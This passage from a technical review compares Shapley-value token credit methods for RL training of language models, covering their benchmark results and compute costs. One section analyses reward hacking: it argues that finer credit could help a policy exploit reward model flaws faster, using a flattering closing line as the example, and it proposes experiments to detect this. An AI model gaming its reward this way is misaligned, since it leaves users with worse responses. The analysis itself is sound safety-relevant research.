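| Segment credit, with limit | 0.495 | 0.403 |
| Segment credit, proportional | 0.522 | 0.436 |

The proportional version beat GRPO by 25% on ESCI and 15% on H&M. It also beat an untrained 32B model on ESCI and nearly matched it on H&M. In a second comparison on H&M, all the reinforcement learning methods started from the same imitation-trained policy. GRPO-λ is a variant of GRPO that adjusts credit over time without a critic.

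| Training method | NDCG, 1.5B model | NDCG, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.304 | 0.384 |
| Imitation | 0.306 | 0.390 |
| GRPO | 0.307 | 0.385 |
| GRPO-λ | 0.317 | 0.393 |
| PPO | 0.333 | 0.403 |
| Segment credit, proportional | 0.361 | 0.422 |

Segment credit improved on the starting policy by about twice as much as PPO did at both model sizes. This is encouraging because PPO's critic can also give different tokens different advantages, which makes PPO a harder comparison than GRPO. The 3B policy came close to GPT-4o, which scored 0.433 without this training.

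GRPO was an unusually weak baseline here. It barely changed the 1.5B policy and made the 3B policy slightly worse. The 7B policy trained with GRPO scored 0.418 on ESCI, below the 0.439 scored by an untrained 1.5B model. Nath and colleagues' curves for H&M show GRPO's test performance collapsing between steps 400 and 750, so a checkpoint from before the collapse might have been a much better baseline.

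The size of the gains is also uncertain because the same untrained 1.5B and 3B models have different scores in the two comparisons on H&M. The 1.5B model scores 0.348 in the first comparison and 0.304 in the second, while the 3B model scores 0.332 and 0.384. These differences of about 0.05 are larger than segment credit's lead over PPO, and neither table has error bars. Still, segment credit beat GRPO at all three model sizes, which would be surprising if it were only luck.

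It is less clear that the gains came from identifying the right phrases. The earlier analysis showed that the proportional formula can reward a harmful phrase in a below-average response, yet the formula did better than the two variants that partly restrain it. A phrase's credit had a correlation of 0.289 with how well the phrase retrieves products on its own. That is much higher than the 0.079 for TF-IDF, a standard measure of how distinctive a word is, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

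A simpler possible explanation for the gain is that the formula, taken literally, doesn't directly update the reasoning before the query. Training with a version of GRPO that updates only the query's tokens would show how much of the gain comes from not updating the reasoning.

Nath and colleagues' task of summarising a customer's tastes is closer to ordinary RLHF, because a learned reward model supplies the score. A separate 32B reward model, used as the judge, preferred the proportional version to GRPO in 49.1% of comparisons and GRPO in 42.5%, with 38 ties. The caption says that each figure includes half the ties, but then the two would add up to 100%. That implies about 455 comparisons, with roughly 223 wins and 193 losses. If the policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in seven. The proportional version's lead over imitation, 53.3% to 28.9%,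 is much more convincing.

### An outside test with a larger model

In *S2T-RLHF*, another group (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used SCAR as a baseline for a method that divides the score first among sentences and then among the tokens of each sentence. To measure a sentence's influence, they replace the sentence with alternative versions and rescore the response, so the reward model doesn't have to score text with gaps. A bargaining rule from game theory sets the sentence shares, and a small network trained alongside the policy sets the token shares.

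The policy was Gemma 2 9B, the reward model had 2B parameters, and the data came from Anthropic. The judges, GPT-4o mini and a 7B reward model, compared the resulting policies. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that S2T-RLHF won minus the percentage it lost.

| Opponent | Margin with GPT-4o mini | Margin with the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | 16.5 | 11.6 |
| Attention | 13.5 | 4.9 |
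| SCAR | 5.0 | 1.7 |

SCAR came closest to the new method with both judges, followed by attention and then the sparse reward. This supports Cao and colleagues' finding that SCAR improves on the sparse reward, and it comes from a group with no reason to favour SCAR. The support is indirect, because Chen and colleagues don't report comparing SCAR directly with the sparse reward, and SCAR's smaller loss to the new method doesn't guarantee that it would beat the sparse reward.

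Chen and colleagues argue that dividing credit very finely amplifies errors in the reward model and makes training unstable. In their stress tests, a version that divided credit only within sentences was less stable early in training than one that divided it only between sentences. They also report that token-level methods can collapse at high learning rates. This is evidence for using larger pieces when training settings are aggressive, but results on the quality of the final responses were mixed. In comparisons with the full method, the token version did better than the sentence version when GPT-4o mini was the judge, and worse when the reward model was.

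The largest policy in these four studies is Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters. The other studies trained models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters, and most of the responses would fit in a paragraph or two. Two other studies from 2026 applied Shapley credit to longer tasks, Li and colleagues to mathematical reasoning and Feng and colleagues to conversations. Both reported gains, but neither divided a preference model's score for a single response, so they don't show whether SCAR's advantage holds for longer responses.

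### Does finer credit make reward hacking better or worse?

Reward hacking means raising the score in ways that don't make the response better. A Shapley split doesn't remove the incentive for this. If the reward model overrates a response by two points, the shares include those two points.

Splitting the score could make the flaw easier to exploit. Suppose a flattering closing line always adds one point to the score but nothing to the quality, and the scores otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 3. If training uses only total scores, it takes about 72 responses with the line and 72 without it for the difference in average score to reach two standard errors. With Shapley shares, the line receives exactly one point in every response that contains it, so a single response is enough to show its effect. Better credit assignment speeds up learning of whatever the reward model rewards, so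 an honest line that added one point would benefit equally.

Cao and colleagues' main evidence against reward hacking is a graph for the film-review task. At the same KL divergence from the reference model, SCAR earns more reward than the sparse method. They conclude that the improvements are genuine and don't come from gibberish. But the reward on the graph is the classifier score that SCAR was trained to maximize. A policy that exploited a flaw in the classifier would also gain a lot of reward with little change in its text.

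Their judge results are more informative. The standard formula for training reward models converts a lead in score into a probability of winning a comparison. The table applies that formula to SCAR's average leads.

| Task and opponent | SCAR's lead in score | Implied win rate | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, sparse | 2.75 | 94% | 61.2% |
| Summaries, attention | 1.50 | 82% | 60.3% |
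| Helpfulness, sparse | 0.38 | 59% | 56.3% |
| Helpfulness, attention | 0.72 | 67% | 54.9% |

This comparison is rough because leads vary between prompts, which lowers the implied win rate, and because the judge may use different criteria from the people who trained the reward model. Even so, the gap for summaries is large. The attention method scored 1.25 points above the sparse reward on summaries, but the judge preferred SCAR to both by almost the same margin. Much of the extra reward seems to have made little difference to the judge's view of the summaries' quality. RED showed the same pattern with some of its models.

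Koo and colleagues argue that explanation-based rewards reduce overfitting to the reward model. On the helpfulness data, SHAP and the sparse reward had similar scores, but SHAP had the higher win rate on AlpacaEval. The sparse policy's win rate was below 50%, so the judge slightly preferred the model from before training. But its win rate was 56.3% (±4 points) on the part of AlpacaEval that resembles the training data, so the policy may simply have become worse at unrelated tasks. On UltraFeedback the pattern reversed, with SHAP scoring higher than the sparse reward but winning less often.

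Nath and colleagues describe GRPO's collapse on H&M as reward hacking. GRPO reached a higher training reward than segment credit (0.760 against 0.698) but did worse on test queries. Its reasoning became shorter around the time its test results fell. Since the test uses the same kind of reward as training, these results are better evidence that GRPO overfit to the training queries than that it exploited a flaw in the reward. Nath and colleagues also trained without a KL penalty, which may have made the collapse more likely.

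Replacing the search system after training is a better test, because a policy that had learned one system's quirks should do badly with another.

| Method | ESCI, same system | ESCI, new system | H&M, same system | H&M, new system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.418 | 0.301 | 0.379 | 0.184 |
| Segment credit, ranks | 0.485 | 0.368 | 0.399 | 0.193 |
| Segment credit, proportional | 0.522 | 0.394 | 0.436 | 0.190 |

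With a search system other than the one used in training, segment credit keeps most of its lead over GRPO on ESCI but loses nearly all of it on H&M. On H&M, the proportional version's score falls by 56% and GRPO's by 51%, which reduces the lead from 0.057 to 0.006. Nath and colleagues conclude that segment credit transfers well while GRPO degrades substantially, which fits the ESCI results better than the H&M results.

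In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the policies trained with finer credit moved further from the reference model and ended with higher rewards. Both results are consistent with finer credit making the policy optimise the reward model harder, which could make its responses better or worse.

*ACE-SQL* (2026) tested a different kind of dense reward on the part of its system that selects the database columns needed to answer a question. Rewarding only exact matches improved selection by 2.7 points. Giving partial credit for nearly correct selections improved it by 0.8 points and made the complete system 1.5 points worse than before reinforcement learning, possibly because the policy learned to make plausible but incomplete selections. SCAR won't necessarily have the same problem, because partial credit changes the total reward a response can earn and an exact Shapley split doesn't.

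None of these experiments separates hacking from faster learning. To separate them, a developer could train one policy with the sparse reward and another with Shapley shares until both reach the same reward score, then ask people to compare their responses. If people preferred the sparse policy's responses, finer credit would be making hacking worse. Cao and colleagues' summaries don't allow this comparison, because the sparse policy finished with a reward score of 1.60 and SCAR with 4.35.

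## What does it cost inside a training loop?

A Shapley split needs many reward model scores for each response, and each score takes a forward pass, in which the model processes one text and returns one number. The extra passes can take up most of a training step's time or very little of it, depending on how many players (tokens or spans) there are and how long the rest of the step takes.

### Passes per training step

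Each step of Cao and colleagues' summarisation task uses 64 responses of 53 tokens. The sparse reward needs 64 passes, one per response. Owen values over a balanced tree need a number of passes that grows with the square of the number of players. If we take the square itself as a rough estimate, using tokens as players requires 53² = 2,809 passes per response, or about 180,000 per step. If a parser cuts each summary into ten phrases, the step needs 6,400. (Counting each coalition in a balanced tree only once lowers these figures by about a quarter, to 130,000 and 4,900.)

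Koo and colleagues give an upper bound of the same kind. For a response of k tokens, their method needs on the order of k² passes, each taking F(k) operations. F(k) also grows with length, so the total grows at least as fast as k³, and doubling the length multiplies it by at least eight. They also timed the reward model with and without explanations at several batch sizes and response lengths, and charted the results. They go through the training data at most twice, once to search for the best weights and once for the final run.

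### Measured GPU hours

On one A100 GPU, 1,000 steps of Cao and colleagues' summarisation training took 48 hours with tokens as players and 7 hours with phrases. Using tokens took about 7 times as long, although it required an estimated 28 times as many passes.

Fixed work could account for this gap, since generating the responses and updating the policy take the same time whatever the players are. If every pass also takes the same time, the two measurements imply about 5.5 hours of fixed work per 1,000 steps, plus 1.5 hours to score phrases or 42.5 hours to score tokens. But ten phrases per summary is only a guess, because Cao and colleagues don't report the average number. With 20 phrases, the pass counts would differ by a factor of 7, and the measurements would imply almost no fixed work.

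The 48 hours are also suspiciously short. At 180,000 passes per step, the reward model would have to score more than 1,000 texts a second, even if the GPU did nothing else. A model with a billion parameters needs about two billion operations per token. If a Reddit post and its summary total 350 tokens, that rate requires about 730 trillion operations a second, while the A100's peak for 16-bit arithmetic is 312 trillion. The lower count for a balanced tree would still require more than 500 trillion. So either the software avoided rereading the post for each coalition, or it ran far fewer passes than estimated.

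A limit on evaluations is a likely reason for fewer passes. SHAP's routine for Owen values accepts such a limit, but Cao and colleagues don't report their setting. A copy of SHAP's documentation on Tessl gives a default of 500 for a related routine that samples orders. With a limit of 500, token-level scoring would take at most about 32,000 passes per step, only five times the estimate for ten phrases.

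A limit could also have left whole branches of the tree undivided, so the "token-level" run may have given many tokens credit calculated for their whole phrase. That could help explain why the token and phrase versions had such similar reward curves.

Cao and colleagues also plot reward against GPU hours for the summarisation task. Token-level SCAR learns more from each step than the attention method but gains reward more slowly per GPU hour. Phrase-level SCAR reaches higher rewards than both the attention method and the sparse reward in the same GPU time. The plot uses one run per method, so it can't show how much each curve varies between runs. Phrase-level SCAR's lead is still believable, because SCAR's final scores on this task were far above the others' over five runs.

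### When the extra scoring matters

A policy generates tokens one after another, but a reward model can process all the tokens of a finished response at once, which uses the hardware much more efficiently. A single scoring pass may therefore take only a small part of the time in a training step.

Suppose scoring takes a fraction s of a training step when the reward is sparse, and a Shapley method needs m reward model passes per response instead of one. If each pass takes the same time, the step becomes 1 + (m − 1)s times as long.

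| Share of the step spent on sparse scoring | 40 passes per response | 100 passes | 2,809 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.04 times as long | 1.10 | 3.8 |
| 1% | 1.39 | 1.99 | 29 |
| 5% | 2.95 | 5.95 | 141 |

Nath and colleagues' search task is close to the best case because the queries are short and each score is quick to compute. They report 13 to 40 coalitions for a typical query of five to eight phrases, although their formula gives 16 to 37. Both ranges are far below their cap of 96. Scoring a coalition takes about 4 milliseconds because it requires running a small text encoder once and looking up the result in a search index, rather than running a large reward model.

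Nath and colleagues report that scoring takes 160 milliseconds per response and generation takes 2,749 milliseconds, and conclude that the overhead is 5.8%. Yet they report that training took 1.6 times as long as GRPO for the same number of steps. They attribute the difference to the overhead accumulating over training, but a 5.8% overhead on every step would make the whole run only 5.8% longer.

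A better explanation may be that the two times refer to different amounts of work. The generation time is labelled as the time for eight responses. If the GPU generates all eight together in 2,749 milliseconds and then scores them one after another, scoring takes 1,280 milliseconds, or 47% of the generation time. That is much closer to the measured slowdown, although it doesn't explain all of it.

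The method can save time overall if it needs fewer steps. On the fashion search task, Nath and colleagues' method reached an NDCG of 0.85 after about 400 steps, while GRPO needed more than 800 to get close. Each step takes 1.6 times as long as a GRPO step, so 400 steps take as long as 640 GRPO steps, which saves at least 20% of the time. Nath and colleagues warn that the overhead is more noticeable with slower reward models, as in their task of summarising customers' tastes.

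In their simulation on the same queries, SCAR's tree needed 90.4 evaluations per response and their adjacent-segment rule needed 39.6. But with eight phrases, a perfectly balanced tree has only 44 distinct coalitions, compared with 37 runs of neighbouring phrases. Much of the reported gap may therefore come from lopsided trees or from counting the same coalition more than once. The difference is larger for longer texts. With 50 segments, a balanced tree has 1,836 coalitions, compared with about 370 runs of up to eight segments.

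### Cheaper signals

Three other ways to produce token rewards need almost no extra passes. The table shows how many passes each method needs for one 53-token summary, using the squared estimates for the Shapley methods.

| Signal | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | 1 | 0 |
| Attention weights | 1 | 0 |
| Prefix scores | 1 | 0 |
| Gradients | 1 | 1 |
| Removing each token in turn | 54 | 0 |
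| Shapley or Owen, ten phrases | 100 | 0 |
| Shapley or Owen, tokens | 2,809 | 0 |

The attention method and RED's prefix credit both reuse the forward pass that produces the sparse score. But if the reward model uses bidirectional attention, prefix credit needs a separate pass for each prefix, because later tokens affect how the model processes earlier ones.

Gradients give a cheap estimate of what would happen if each token were missing. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, start with the list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents each token inside the reward model. They estimate how much the reward R would fall if a padding token's embedding $e_\varnothing$ replaced the embedding $e_i$ of token i:

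$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R \cdot (e_i - e_\varnothing).$$

The gradient $\nabla_{e_i} R$ describes how the reward changes when token $i$'s embedding $e_i$ changes slightly. One backward pass computes the gradients for every token and takes about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass. Together, the forward and backward passes take about as much arithmetic as three forward passes, whatever the response's length, although each pass takes longer on a longer response.

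The formula assumes that the reward changes at a constant rate from the real token to the padding token, which can be badly wrong. Even an exact result would only be leave-one-out credit, which gives nothing to a point made twice. The formula also requires access to the reward model's internals, so a developer couldn't use it with a search system that returns only a ranking.

Wu and colleagues used this method to divide scores from process reward models, which rate the steps of a solution. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.0% accuracy on mathematics benchmarks with a reward for the final answer alone, 50.6% with the process reward added, and 53.8% with the token rewards. The 3.2-point gain from the token rewards is good evidence that a signal requiring little compute can help. Wu and colleagues also report that training converged about four times as fast as with the final-answer reward.

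The 53.8% comes from a version that takes more computation because it combines gradients from several points between the padding embedding and the real one. The single-gradient version reached 52.6%. The replacement token mattered more than this extra computation, since using an end-of-text token instead of padding lowered accuracy from 53.8% to 50.3%.

Wu and colleagues write that their token rewards add up to the original reward R, but their formula gives each of the N tokens the full R plus a softmax share of 0.6R, for a total of (N + 0.6)R. With several hundred tokens, the typical difference between two tokens' rewards is tiny compared with R. The method's success therefore doesn't show that gradients divide a score as well as Shapley values do. A useful experiment would give both methods the same GPU time and the same formula for turning credit into rewards.

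### Cutting the cost

Batching is the simplest improvement. Each coalition of a response can be scored independently, so a GPU can process many of them together. SHAP's *Explain PyTorch MobileNetV2 using the Partition*, an image-classifier example, allows up to 10,000 evaluations in batches of 50, so it needs at most 200 calls instead of 10,000. Batching doesn't reduce the arithmetic, so it stops helping once the GPU is fully occupied.

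Reusing earlier computation reduces the arithmetic. When a model processes text from left to right, its internal results for the prompt are the same for every coalition, so the software can compute them once and keep them in memory. With a 300-token post and a 53-token summary, each later pass processes 53 tokens instead of 353, which is 85% fewer.

Coalitions that begin with the same pieces can share the computation for those pieces as well as for the prompt. If a response has ten pieces of equal length, and blanks of the same length replace any missing ones, scoring all 1,024 coalitions separately means processing 10,240 pieces. But the first piece has only two possible versions, the first two pieces together have four, and so on, so a program that saves the results for every shared beginning processes 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 pieces. This cuts the arithmetic by about four fifths without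 changing any piece's share of the score, but the saved results take up GPU memory. The method doesn't work for models that process text in both directions, such as the BERT-type classifiers common in sentiment tasks.

Replacing a 3B reward model with a 1B model cuts the arithmetic in each pass to about a third, but the shares then split the smaller model's score instead of the larger model's. Because Shapley values are additive, the error in each piece's share is that piece's Shapley share of the difference between the two models' scores. A developer can keep the total correct by running the larger model once on the full response and adding any difference at the last token. The split within the response may still be wrong, so it would be sensible to compare the two models' shares on a sample of responses.

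Calculating shares for only some responses saves a proportional amount of time. The remaining responses can use the sparse reward, which has the same total if the shares add up to the full score. If a developer uses SCAR's formula and calculates shares for a random quarter of the responses, the average return-to-go is the same as if they had calculated shares for every response and divided α by four. An α of 0.8 then behaves like 0.2 on average, with more noise. This weakens both SCAR's credit signal and its bias against text that makes earlier text more useful.

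When every response in a group has the same score, GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero. Nath and colleagues' method multiplies the shares by that advantage, so skipping the share calculation for these groups saves time without changing the update.

Another option is to cap the number of coalitions scored per response. Nath and colleagues tested two caps low enough to affect 39% and 61% of H&M queries. They write that these settings performed worse because the credit was noisier. But in the matching runs on ESCI, both settings did better than three of the six where the cap rarely or never applied. The scores vary too much to prove that a low cap is harmless, but they don't clearly show that it hurts performance.

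### A 10,000-token reasoning trace

Reasoning models write much longer responses than the ones in these experiments. According to Zhang, DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens per problem on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students.

The table assumes a trace of 10,000 tokens, with 20 tokens per sentence and 200 per reasoning step. It uses the squared estimate and a 1B reward model on an A100 running at peak speed. The times are optimistic because real programs don't reach that speed, and because the calculation omits the prompt and the extra arithmetic that attention needs for long texts.

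| Players | Number of players | Passes for one response | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 74 days |
| Sentences | 500 | 250,000 | 4.5 hours |
| Steps | 50 | 2,500 | 2.7 minutes |

Token-level values are infeasible, and sentence-level values are impractical for training. Even at step level, a batch of 64 responses would take almost three hours of GPU time per update. This is much longer than generation takes, even though generating such long responses is slow. Generating 10,000 tokens takes about as much arithmetic as scoring them once with a model of the same size. If generation uses the GPU only a hundredth as efficiently as scoring, 2,500 scoring passes still take 25 times as long as generating the response.

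With steps of the same length, a 23,000-token trace has 2.3 times as many steps as a 10,000-token trace and each pass is 2.3 times as long, so it takes about 12 times as much compute.

Sampling would let step-level credit use much less compute. One random order of the 50 steps and its reverse take about 100 passes, or around 6 seconds at peak speed, although the estimates would be rough. Nath and colleagues' adjacent-segment rule, with runs of up to eight steps, needs about 370 passes. Their method deletes the missing text, so most of these passes are short, and together they process as much text as 33 passes over the full trace. But the longest run covers only 1,600 tokens, so the rule misses any link between distant steps.
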